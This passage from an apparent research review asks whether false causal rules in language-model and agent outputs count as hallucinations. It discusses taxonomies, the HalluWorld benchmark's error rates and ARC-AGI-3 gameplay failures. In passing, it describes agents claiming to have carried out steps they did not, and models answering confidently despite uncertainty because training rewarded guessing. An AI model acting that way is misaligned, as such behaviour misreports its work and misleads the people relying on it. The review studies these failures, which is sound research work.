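"Logical flaw" also corresponds to a category in these taxonomies. Huang and colleagues include logical inconsistency as a kind of faithfulness hallucination. In their example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. The last step doesn't follow from the one before. ChatGPT-3.5's argument has no such gap:

1. Releasing the phase with the fewest vehicles improves traffic most.
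2. ELWL has the fewest vehicles.
3. Therefore, releasing ELWL improves traffic most.

The conclusion follows from the premises and the second premise is true, but the first is false, so the argument is valid but unsound. Lai and colleagues print only the end of the answer, so an earlier passage may have repeated the hint about long queues and contradicted the conclusion. Dropping the hint would remove any such contradiction, but the rule would still be false.

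Other surveys define logical errors similarly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines a logical inconsistency as reasoning that contradicts itself. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy with 11 detailed categories, puts "logical errors" under internal inconsistency, which a reader can judge without outside facts. A reader who knew nothing about traffic could find the mistake in the algebra but not the one in the traffic rule. Cossio counts wrong arithmetic as a logical inconsistency and mentions unsupported causal relationships only when discussing summarization, where a system may infer a cause that the original text doesn't give.

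*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats logical inconsistencies as a main class of hallucination, alongside factual and faithfulness errors. Its description of the class mentions errors in reasoning, which could be read to include a false causal rule. However, its narrower formal definition requires two statements in the response to contradict each other, so consistent use of a false rule would not meet it.

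Li and colleagues also give a general definition, which has the opposite problem of being too broad. It counts any answer outside a question's set of acceptable answers as a hallucination. ChatGPT-3.5's answer qualifies, but so would a misread count or a badly timed plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct answer in unexpected wording would qualify, because the definition compares text rather than meaning.

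Cossio takes a similarly broad definition from a theoretical paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The definition compares a model with a computable function f that gives the one correct output for every input. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input. The paper proves that hallucination is inevitable by constructing a function that disagrees with the model's outputs, which shows that no model can be right about every possible function. If f gives the best signal phase for every set of vehicle counts, any wrong choice of phase counts as a mismatch, whatever caused it, so the definition can't help an engineer distinguish a false rule from a miscounted queue.

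### The agent loop and the missing estimate

One might expect a taxonomy made for agents to do better, since agents act and their actions have effects. Lin and colleagues write out the control loop in symbols, starting from the agent's goal and belief state:

- **Reasoning:** plan = Φ(belief, goal)
- **Execution:** action = E(belief, plan)
- **Feedback:** reward = R(state, action)
- **Environment transition:** the next state is drawn from T(state, action)
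- **Perception:** next observation = Z(next state, belief, action)
- **Memorization:** next memory = L_M(memory, action, next observation)
- **Belief update:** next belief = L_B(belief, next memory, action, reward, next observation)

Φ, E, L_M and L_B stand for whatever process the agent uses at each stage. T is the environment's transition rule.

Lin and colleagues name five types of agent hallucination:

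| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent makes a plausible plan that is logically flawed or unsupported |
| Execution | The agent claims to have carried out a step that it has not, for example after choosing an irrelevant tool or inventing a setting |
| Perception | The agent's internal observation differs from the actual environment |
| Memorization | The agent relies on outdated, invented or confused memories |
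| Communication | Agents pass one another inaccurate or misleading information |

Reasoning hallucinations can be divided further by the stage at which they occur. During *goal understanding*, the agent may misinterpret what the user wants. During *intention decomposition*, it may break the task into the wrong parts, perhaps omitting one or putting them in the wrong order. During *planning generation*, it may make a faulty plan for one of the parts.

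To plan well, an agent needs an estimate of T to predict what each action would do. The loop has no symbol for this estimate. It could be part of the belief state, which Lin and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective understanding of its environment, but none of the five types covers the belief update. The estimate could instead be part of Φ, the process that produces plans, and a wrong estimate would then lead to a planning generation hallucination.

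The survey comes closest to false causal rules in its list of what causes bad plans, which includes conflicting rules, causal inversion and causal misattribution under "Planning Information Misapplication". It therefore treats causal errors as a source of faulty plans and not as a separate type of error. Under this classification, a false rule that happened to produce a good plan would not be a reasoning hallucination, but a plan that followed from true beliefs and put the steps in a bad order could be one.

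Some false rules could also count as execution hallucinations. According to Lin and colleagues, these often arise when an agent's internal representation of a tool differs from what the tool does, frequently because of poor documentation. A mistaken belief about what a tool does is a false causal rule. A mistake about valve B looks like an execution hallucination if the model can operate the valve through an undocumented software command, but like a reasoning hallucination if the model writes a plan for a human operator to open it.

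Lin and colleagues include world models among the remedies they review. These systems supply knowledge of how the world works, such as Newton's laws or the need to clean ingredients before cooking. The survey therefore includes a remedy for an agent's poor grasp of T, although its taxonomy has no name for the error.

### A definition based on a reference world

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these cases with one definition, which they first published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference world and that researchers should state which one they are using. They define it as

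W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world. H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions, conversations and logs. R is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history can occur. Three more components are needed to judge a model's response to an input x:

- The **view function**, V(W, x), selects the part of the world that is relevant to the input and available to the model.
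- The **conflict policy**, P, determines which source to trust when sources disagree.
- The **truth function**, truth(x, c), uses W and P to label a claim c as true, false or unknown.

If y is the model's output and C(y) is the set of individual claims that a user can find in it, then

y hallucinates if and only if truth(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

For the traffic experiment, one can use CityFlow as the reference world:

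| Component | In the traffic experiment |
|---|---|
| S | The position and speed of every vehicle, and the phase of every light |
| H | The prompts and the phases chosen so far |
| R | CityFlow's rules for moving vehicles, and its schedule of arrivals |
| V | The vehicle counts in the prompt |
| P | The simulator overrides the prompt and anything the model learned in training |

ChatGPT-3.5's answer contains the true claim that ELWL has the fewest vehicles and the claim that releasing the phase with the fewest vehicles improves traffic most. To test the second claim, one can run CityFlow from the same state four times, once with each phase, and compare how many of the original vehicles are still queuing when the green ends. ELWL leaves all 14 waiting, while NLSL can release seven. By this measure the second claim is false, so the answer contains a hallucination.

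This result depends on how the rule is interpreted. "Improves traffic" can't be tested until someone specifies a measure and a period of time. ChatGPT-3.5's sentence could also be about this intersection or about intersections in general. A single counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold in every case, but it takes many runs to test one that is supposed to hold in most cases. Liu and colleagues leave these choices to whoever designs the evaluation, but ask designers to preserve any uncertainty the model expresses, because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

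The definition applies even when the model could not see the relevant information. In the 2023 Nobel Prize example, the model has no documents to consult, but naming Murakami is still a hallucination. Likewise, ChatGPT-3.5's lack of access to CityFlow's transition rule does not exempt its false claim from the definition.

The conflict policy can matter more. If the roads beyond the NLSL lanes were full, giving those lanes a green would do no good, and the prompt's advice to favour long queues would be wrong for this intersection. A model that repeated that advice would be hallucinating if the policy gives the simulator priority over the prompt, but not if the prompt has priority.

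### Rules of the world and states of the world

The formal definition covers false causal rules, because R can contain transition rules. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that a reference world may include them. In their chess example, a model falsely claims that White can capture Black's queen in one move, although a pawn is in the way. The claim is about what an action can achieve, and checking it requires both the position of the pieces and the rules for moving them.

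In a web-browsing example, however, they explain the idea more narrowly. An agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. After this example, they distinguish three kinds of error in agents:

- **Hallucination:** the agent is wrong about the state of its environment
- **Planning:** its beliefs are right, but it chooses the wrong action
- **Instruction-following:** its beliefs are right, but it disregards the goal

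ChatGPT-3.5's printed answer contains no error about the state, since ELWL did have the fewest vehicles. By the short description, it was not a hallucination. It was not a planning error either, because the model's belief about the effect of a green light was false. It would count as a planning error only if that category requires correct beliefs about the state alone.

A footnote adds to the uncertainty by describing R as "a bit of syntactic sugar", a notational convenience, because one could list the possible combinations of state and history and leave out the rules. For a deterministic system, the list would contain the same information. If every history with an open valve B ends in a higher water level, the list shows what the valve does. But the list doesn't give probabilities. If a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, both outcomes are possible, so the list can't be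 used to refute a model that puts the success rate at 50%. The reference world would also have to include the probabilities, which one can estimate by running a simulator many times.

The formal definition is the better guide to what Liu and colleagues mean. Elsewhere they describe the reference world for agents as "environment dynamics", which includes how the environment changes, not just its present state. But the short description could mislead someone designing a test. Liu and colleagues propose that future benchmarks for agents separately score whether claims match the state, whether actions are valid and whether the task succeeds. ChatGPT-3.5's answer would get full marks for its claims about the state and for choosing a permitted phase, and lose marks only for the result, so its mistake would look like a planning error. A separate score for claims about the effects of actions would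 prevent this. HalluWorld, the group's own benchmark, includes questions about causes.

### Three variants of the traffic error

Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for a false picture of the world. They separate it from planning errors, failures to follow instructions and *incentive errors*, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because its training or prompt encouraged it to. Three invented variants of the traffic case test these distinctions. In each, the model counts the vehicles correctly and chooses ELWL.

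| Variant | What the model writes | Intended category |
|---|---|---|
| A | NLSL would bring the most relief, but I will clear the one vehicle in ELWL first and release NLSL next | Planning error |
| B | NLSL would bring the most relief, but the driver approaching in ELWL should not have to stop | Instruction-following error |
| C | ELWL will bring the most relief because it has the fewest vehicles (the model is unsure, but its training rewarded confident answers) | Incentive error |

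In variant A, the model uses the right rule and counts but puts the phases in a bad order. In variant B, it optimizes for one driver's convenience instead of the prompt's goal, the greatest improvement in traffic. The written reasoning makes both errors easy to distinguish from a false causal rule.

However, Lai and colleagues' prompt asks which signal would most improve traffic, so the final answer, "ELWL", amounts to a claim that ELWL would do so. That claim is false, and under the formal definition one false claim makes an output a hallucination, so variants A and B would count as hallucinations too. Whenever a prompt asks for the best action, every wrong choice is a false claim, and the definition cannot distinguish planning errors from hallucinations.

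An evaluator can restore the distinction by deciding which claims an action implies. Clicking a button implies that the button exists. Choosing a phase implies that the phase is available but need not imply that it is the best one. Under this convention, variants A and B contain no false claims if the prompt asks the model to choose a phase instead of naming the most effective one. ChatGPT-3.5's original answer still contains one, because the model wrote down the false rule.

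Variant C is harder to separate from ChatGPT-3.5's real answer because the two could match word for word, and the formal definition applies only to the text. Both are hallucinations by that definition, even though Liu and colleagues describe incentive errors as a different kind of failure. Telling them apart requires evidence about the model's uncertainty, which a single answer doesn't provide.

### Hallucination as overconfidence

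Kalai and colleagues treat uncertainty of the kind in variant C as central to hallucination. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as one kind of error among others. They argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. When they asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

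"Why Language Models Hallucinate" distinguishes between errors about arbitrary facts and errors from a poor model of a pattern. Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out Kalai's. Counting the letters in a word follows a pattern, but a model may fail to capture it. The claim about the emptiest lanes is more like the counting error, because queues respond to green lights in a fairly regular way, and experience at one intersection can help a model predict what will happen at another.

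Better calibration, meaning a closer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, could help in a control task. The traffic prompt required ChatGPT-3.5 to choose one of the four phases. If the model could have declined, a fixed timer could have taken over, and travel times were shorter under the timer than under ChatGPT-3.5 on all three recordings from Jinan.

Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining can reduce hallucinations but point out that it does not correct a false picture of the world. An agent that doesn't know about a "Submit" button may admit that it is unsure how to continue, but it still won't submit the form. This objection is weaker when a reasonable fallback exists, as it does for traffic lights. However, a model that is confident in a false rule will not switch to the fallback. The traffic study did not measure ChatGPT-3.5's confidence, so its results can't show whether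 the option to decline would have helped.

### The case against the word

One can also argue that a wrong causal rule is an ordinary reasoning error and that calling it a hallucination only causes confusion. The psychological meaning of the word supports this view. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* quotes a definition of hallucination as a perception without an appropriate external stimulus. GPT-4's report of 42 vehicles where there were nine is a reasonable analogy, since most of those vehicles did not exist. But ChatGPT-3.5 identified the emptiest lanes correctly and was wrong only about what releasing them would do. Similarly, many people believe that turning a thermostat up to 28 heats a room faster, and this mistake is not normally called a hallucination.

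Huang and colleagues partly support this view by listing reasoning failure as a cause of hallucination rather than a type of it. Others object more generally to the word "hallucination". Liu and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2023 essay "LLMs confabulate not hallucinate" and reply that the term is too well established to replace.

Calling a false causal rule a hallucination has a basis in common usage. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as "stating incorrect 'facts' with high confidence", and the emptiest-lanes claim fits that description if a general rule can count as a fact. Like an invented citation, the claim is fluent and plausible enough to mislead a reader who doesn't know the subject.

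The broad label is a problem when people use it to choose a remedy or measure progress. Liu and colleagues note that retrieval, which gives a model relevant documents to consult, greatly reduces errors in factual question answering but barely helps when the reference world is the dynamics of an environment. A method that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" might therefore have no effect on false causal rules. Likewise, HeraldLight's very low hallucination rate might not mean that it produces few false causal rules.

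The label "logical flaw" can also mislead, because it suggests checking whether each step follows from the last. In ChatGPT-3.5's printed argument the conclusion did follow, so an engineer who looked only for unsupported facts or invalid steps could approve the answer. Simulating the intersection under each of the four phases would expose the mistake.

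## HalluWorld: causal and perceptual errors measured in the same environments

Someone who knew how queues behave had to read ChatGPT-3.5's answer to find its false rule about empty lanes. Liu, Gangal and colleagues automate much of this work in *HalluWorld*, a benchmark from May 2026. They describe small computer environments to language models, ask what is there and what an action will do, and check the answers against the environment. The benchmark uses the reference-world definition of hallucination from Liu and colleagues.

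HalluWorld uses the same environments for questions about facts (perceptual questions) and questions about causes, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly. In simple grid games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of perceptual questions and 25.3% of causal questions wrong. But in chess and in records of software work, it got only about 1% of causal questions wrong.

### Three environments and five types of question

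The grid games, called gridworlds, have 33 levels and 839 questions. An agent moves from square to square, picking up keys, opening doors and pushing boulders. Some levels have special rules. Fire blocks the way until something wet puts it out, and floodwater covers another row of squares at each step.

The 350 chess questions start from puzzle positions on the website Lichess. A program first plays 14 random legal moves from each position, so that a model can't rely on remembering the puzzle. The remaining 529 questions are about terminal sessions in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, attempted 110 software tasks by typing commands to a Linux computer. Liu and colleagues chose a weak model because they expected it to leave a longer and messier record for other models to interpret.

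| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Read something off the current observation | Say whether a red ball is visible |
| Memory | Keep track of things over several earlier observations | Count the black pieces captured in a long list of moves |
| Causal | Explain an outcome, or work out what an action would lead to | Say why the agent was able to open a grey door |
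| Uncertainty | Judge whether the evidence supports an answer | Say what is in a room that nobody has entered |
| Compound | Combine evidence from several places | Give a legal chess move after reading 40 or more moves, with no board |

In one example of a causal error, the agent found a grey key under a boulder and used it to open a grey door. GPT-4o answered that the door opened because the agent pushed the boulder, and o3-mini answered that the door had been unlocked all along. GPT-5.5 correctly said the key had opened it.

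A program computes the correct answers in gridworlds and chess. For terminals, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and reference answers using the session record and snapshots of the files. Fixed rules then score the replies, without a human or model judge.

### Two questions about one terminal session

In one session, the agent tries to compile a C++ program on a Linux computer. Compilation fails because line 11 of `stdafx.h` includes `windows.h`, which the computer doesn't have. The agent deletes the `windows.h` include from a different file, `stdafx.cpp`, compiles again, and gets the same error. A few commands later, it repeats the deletion, with the same result.

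The record gives two details about the program's folder after each command: the time of its last modification, and a code computed from the list of files in it. Here are six of the commands, with times shortened to their last three digits:

| Command | Modification time | Code for the file list |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | 356 | 661d |
| 250 | 356 | 48dd |
| 252 | 356 | 48dd |
| 253 | 371 | e0cf |
| 255 | 372 | e0cf |
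| 256 | 372 | 3dfc |

The perceptual question is which commands changed the code but not the time. Answering it takes care, but the record contains everything needed. At command 250, the code goes from 661d to 48dd while the time stays at 356. Command 253 changes both, and command 256 changes only the code, so the answer is 250 and 256.

The causal question is about an intervention: what would have happened to the error if command 257 had deleted the request from `stdafx.h` instead of `stdafx.cpp`? The listed answer is that the error would have disappeared, because the error message names `stdafx.h` as the file making the request. The agent seems to have had the answer wrong, since it kept acting as though editing `stdafx.cpp` would remove the error.

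Nobody made the edit in the question, so the record can't confirm the answer, and GPT-5.4 had to infer it. The answer here is probably right, unless another file also includes `windows.h`, but "truth computed from the environment" better describes the gridworlds, where a program can run the action.

### The gap in gridworlds

Liu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning, which lets a model write at length before it answers. The figures in this table are error rates for models using extended reasoning.

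| Model | Gridworld: perceptual | Gridworld: causal | Chess: perceptual | Chess: causal | Terminal: perceptual | Terminal: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 26.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 22.7% | 48.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 44.0% | 18.1% | 9.4% |

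Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 got 3.7% of perceptual questions and 20.1% of causal questions wrong in gridworlds. The gap between the two error rates is wide for all the strongest models there, but mostly absent among weaker ones because they also make many perceptual errors. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, got 34.9% of perceptual questions and 30.9% of causal questions wrong.

The gridworld comparison is flawed, though, because the causal and perceptual levels used different input formats. Models received the grid as a list of objects, a drawing made of text characters, or a longer "Memory" format that combines the two and adds earlier observations. Every causal level used the Memory format, and no perceptual level did. GPT-5.5's error rate was 21.3% with the Memory format, 3.1% with drawings and 1.1% with lists, so some of its errors on causal levels may come from the longer input.

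Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's 21.3% covers the causal levels and some memory and uncertainty levels in the same format. Its rate for the causal levels alone was 25.3%, so it must have done better on the others. The same holds for Opus 4.6, with 15.5% for the whole format and 20.1% for the causal levels. A fairer test would present the same causal level in all three formats. Liu and colleagues did something like this in a separate experiment with moving agents, where the Memory format gave better results than the drawing in five of eight causal levels.

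There are also only nine causal levels, and five of them share one layout with different rules or signs, so misunderstanding that one puzzle leads to errors in all five. But the causal error rate seems to include every question in these levels, including some in each level about whether an object is present. If models got most of those right, their error rate on the strictly causal questions was higher than the table shows.

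Liu and colleagues write that performance on a level about rotation "collapses to near 0%" for all models when the grid is shown as a drawing, which is hard to reconcile with the perceptual error rate of 0.4% in the table. If they are right, that rate looks too low, and the true gap between causal and perceptual error rates would be somewhat smaller.

### Where GPT-5.5 had no gap

Chess has two causal questions. In one, the model determines whether a hypothetical move would leave the side to move in check. In the other, it counts the pieces that would lose all their defenders after one or two hypothetical moves. Each question is used with 50 positions, so GPT-5.5's 1.0% error rate is one mistake in 100 answers, and it can evidently work out the result of a hypothetical action.

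GPT-5.5 may do worse in gridworlds because the rules are less familiar. Chess rules appear in many books and websites, whereas Liu and colleagues built the fire, flood and gate rules for their own levels. But the Claude models presumably learned the rules of chess too, and they still got nearly half of the causal chess questions wrong, so a model may know the rules and fail to apply them to a particular board.

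A false fact can also lead to a wrong causal answer. In another version of the chess test, the models were given the correct board along with a line of standard chess notation in which two pieces had swapped places. GPT-5.5's causal error rate rose from 1.0% to 9.0%, and o3's from 2.0% to 11.0%. Both models could still apply the rules for how pieces move, but they had probably started some of their calculations from the wrong position.

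In terminal sessions, uncertainty questions were the hardest for every thinking model. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of them wrong, and Opus 4.6 got 39.4%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to abstain, in which models gave a definite answer when they should have said the evidence was insufficient. That may be true of many questions, but both of the examples they print have a definite answer. In one, a script has saved a set of model weights, and the question is whether those weights contain the results of training. They don't, because the script never trained anything. A model that assumes they do has made a causal mistake, because it has inferred that training happened from a file that training normally produces.

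GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. GPT-5.5 also had the lowest overall error rate in the other two environments, which somewhat eases this concern.

Stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI introduced a successor to GPT-5.5 in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as releases in a newer line of Claude models. Nobody appears to have published HalluWorld results for any of these, so the 25.3% measured for GPT-5.5 may not hold for its successors.

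### Extended reasoning and causal errors

One might expect a model to predict better when it has room to think. In gridworlds, extended reasoning did reduce perceptual errors in the Claude models, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus 4.6. But causal errors went up, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for two models, with these causal error rates:

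| Model and environment | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, gridworlds | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 25.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5, gridworlds | 24.5% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 24.7% | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6, terminals | 10.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5, terminals | 6.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Reasoning helped in terminals, though Sonnet did slightly worse at the low setting. In chess, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's causal errors from 43.0% to 1.0% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 52.0% to 13.0%. The Claude models improved much less, with Sonnet going from 49.0% to 44.0% and Opus from 50.0% to 48.0%.

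Models with extended reasoning could use about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to think, while the others had only 256 for their whole answer. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference exaggerates the advantage of reasoning models over standard ones in terminals. A model with 256 tokens also can't write out much of a chess calculation. But the unequal limits can't easily explain the gridworld result, because the Claude models did worse there with the larger limit.

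Liu and colleagues hypothesize that rereading helps with perceptual questions because a careful reader can find the answers in the text. They suggest that causal questions require forward simulation, working out what will follow from an action, and that a longer simulation gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate states. They did not examine the models' written reasoning to test this hypothesis.

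HalluWorld's results only partly fit the hypothesis. If each additional stretch of reasoning led to more invention, errors should rise steadily with length. Sonnet's errors rose by 5.3 points when reasoning was turned on, but by only 2.1 more between the low and highest settings. GPT-5.5's errors barely changed. On chess questions, which also require forward simulation, reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-5.5's mistakes.

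Six of the nine causal levels are in a "hard" subset with separate scores. Averaged over those six, reasoning slightly lowered the error rates of both Claude models, and Opus's error rate rose by at most 4.1 points on any one of them. Its overall rise of 5.1 points must therefore come largely from the other three levels, Fire Crossing, Flood Room and Forking Paths. Flood Room requires a model to predict exactly which squares will be under water at a later step. Opus and Sonnet made no errors there, while o3, which always reasons before it answers, got 43.3% wrong. This gives some support to the hypothesis, although o3 differs from the Claude models in many other ways.

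*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) may explain part of what goes wrong. It found that reasoning which ends in a wrong answer usually goes wrong early, and that the model then writes many more steps that are plausible in themselves and consistent with the early mistake. If a model starts with a false rule about how a gate works, further reasoning may only develop the consequences of that rule. The study also found that wrong answers come with longer reasoning, but this alone doesn't show that length causes errors, since an early mistake can itself lead to a longer answer. HalluWorld's comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of length because the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

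*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in an earlier generation of models on a grade-prediction task. With longer reasoning, some models shifted from sensible assumptions to details that had a plausible but misleading connection to the result. Showing them a few solved examples largely corrected this. The models apparently lacked evidence about how the variables were related, which longer reasoning couldn't supply.

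### Gates that stay open, and an accurate notice board

Two of the gridworld puzzles come close to testing a causal rule. They have the same layout but differ in what happens after a gate opens. In Persistent Chain, the gate stays open permanently, while in Continuous Chain it locks again when the agent removes the object that opened it. Each level has one version with a notice board stating the rule and one without, where the model must infer the rule from how the level works.

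| Model | Persistent, no board | Persistent, board | Continuous, no board | Continuous, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% | 11.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 50.0% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

(The Claude models here are without extended reasoning.)

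A model that always expects gates to lock again would do well in Continuous Chain and badly in Persistent Chain. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. Without a board, it got 8.8% wrong in Continuous Chain and 56.2% wrong in Persistent Chain. Of the 15 models and settings tested, 11 did worse in Persistent Chain than in Continuous Chain when there was no board. Liu and colleagues designed the level to catch this bias, and the results are the best sign in HalluWorld of a false causal rule. The rule is true in many video games, where gates do close when the weight comes off. The evidence would be stronger with the models' individual answers, because the questions in Persistent Chain might simply be harder.

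Opus's errors rose from 28.4% to 42.0% with the notice board, even though the board states the correct rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules, even accurate ones, can disrupt a model's own causal reasoning. But the board in Persistent Chain helped eight of the 15 models and settings, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, and made five worse. It affected GPT-5.5 only slightly.

In another level with the same layout, the board falsely claims that the gates lock again, though a correct note is also present. Opus got 35.0% wrong there, less than with the accurate board, so it does not seem to have believed whatever the board said. As with the hint in the traffic experiment, an engineer would have to test how a written rule affects the particular model.

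### Answering while an agent moves

In the main tests, a model reads a description and answers. Liu and colleagues also asked questions during play, as a user might question a working agent. In one condition, the model received a running conversation of each action and the observation that followed. In the comparison condition, it saw the same states without that conversation.

GPT-5.5's overall error rate fell from 40.7% to 27.4%. Five of the 12 models had statistically significant improvements, and none got significantly worse. On causal levels, the error rate fell for ten models, including by 15.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 for DeepSeek-V3, and rose slightly for the two Claude models. The causal error rate also fell by an average of 1.8 points with each successive fifth of the route, whereas the error rate in the long compound levels rose by 6.5 points.

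This fits the idea that seeing the results of actions helps a model work out the rules. A conversation that shows a key opening a gate, and the gate staying open after the agent removes the key, contains direct evidence about the gate. However, the models did not choose the actions, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini plan every route to give them all the same experience. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of watching another agent's interventions. A model that chose its own actions might learn more, because it could try the action that would settle a doubt, or less, because believing a false rule could keep it from ever trying that action.

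### From one outcome to a general rule

ChatGPT-3.5 stated a general rule about traffic. Most causal questions in HalluWorld instead ask about a single outcome, and a model can predict that outcome wrongly for several reasons. Suppose that in an invented version of Flood Room, water covers row 1 at step 1, row 2 at step 2, and so on. If the agent reaches row 5 at step 4, the row will still be dry.

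- A model that thinks the water advances two rows at a time predicts that row 5 will be flooded. Its rule is false.
- A model with the right rule might miscount and have the agent arrive at step 5. It also predicts a flooded row, but its mistake is in the calculation.
- A model that thinks the water never moves predicts a dry row. Its answer is correct and its rule is false.

Calculation mistakes are common in long problems. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required rearranging items with a fixed set of operations. GPT-4o solved 78% of the ten-operation puzzles and 34% of the 30-operation puzzles. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the drop to the model losing track of the current arrangement as its reasoning gets longer. Across 12 models, the share of puzzles solved was between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% when models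 could hand the work to a program.

A calculator would help such a model more than a better rule would, though an engineer who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model doesn't understand the operations. Persistent Chain has only three steps, so long calculations are unlikely to explain the errors there. A false belief about the gates is more plausible, and a simulator would help only if the model used it to check that belief.

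A more direct test would ask the model to state the rule for the gates and then predict several outcomes that depend on it, including some where a false rule would lead to a wrong prediction. It would also help to know where the model got the rule. In HalluWorld, the model either reads the rule on a board or has to infer it from a description, whereas a player of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules by acting.

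## ARC-AGI-3: wrong theories of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying the controls. In HalluWorld, models mostly predict outcomes from a description, but in ARC-AGI-3 they have to infer the rules from the effects of their own actions. A model can bring a false causal rule from training or form one by misinterpreting the results of its actions.

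In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Records of their play contain both kinds of false rule. By November the top score was 100%. The models had improved, and testers had begun letting them keep more of their earlier reasoning.

### Games without instructions

The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The others are harder, and the foundation keeps them private so that developers can't prepare for them. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid and up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to make the games resemble existing ones.

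The first level of each game is a tutorial, easy enough that a player pressing buttons at random sometimes wins. In the game ls20, the chance of this is 1 in 355. Later levels combine several rules and require a fuller understanding of the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first encounter.

A model's score on a level it completes depends on how many actions it took:

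level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure comes from a typical successful tester. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game contributes a fifteenth of the total.

Experiments count as actions, but they are usually worth running. On a level that takes a person 20 actions, a model that plays equally well but uses two extra actions to test a rule scores (20/22)² ≈ 83%, while a model that never wins because its rule is false scores zero.

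### Correct observations and a false picture of the game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) draws on 160 replays of the two models, including their reasoning. The researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures and call the first the most dominant, but give no counts.

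In that first failure, the model identifies what an action does but doesn't work out how the effect helps it win. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner by turning a bucket the right way and dipping it in paint. By step 4, Opus had identified that the control ACTION3 turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed ACTION5 pour or dip paint. Both observations were correct, but Opus never combined them and scored zero. Turning the bucket, dipping it and comparing the result with the picture would have shown the connection. Strictly speaking, Opus lacked a causal rule here rather than holding a false one.

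Opus's attempt at cn04 does contain false rules. By step 23, Opus had turned a shape and then placed it successfully, which is the right way to play. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which is not the goal. By step 60 it was also mistaking the top row of the grid for a measure of progress, and it spent much of the opening clicking around based on that theory. Opus scored zero again.

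Opus could have tested the theory about the top row by deliberately making a bad move. If it had moved a correctly placed shape away and the row had still advanced, the row could not have been measuring progress. Good moves are a poor test because a row that changes after every action also changes after good ones. Opus could have checked the theory about overlap just as easily by making two shapes overlap completely and seeing whether the level ended.

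### Mistaking the game for a familiar one

The second failure starts when models explain a new game as a version of a familiar one it resembles. Across the replays, these included Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. GPT-5.5 took cd82 for a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour.

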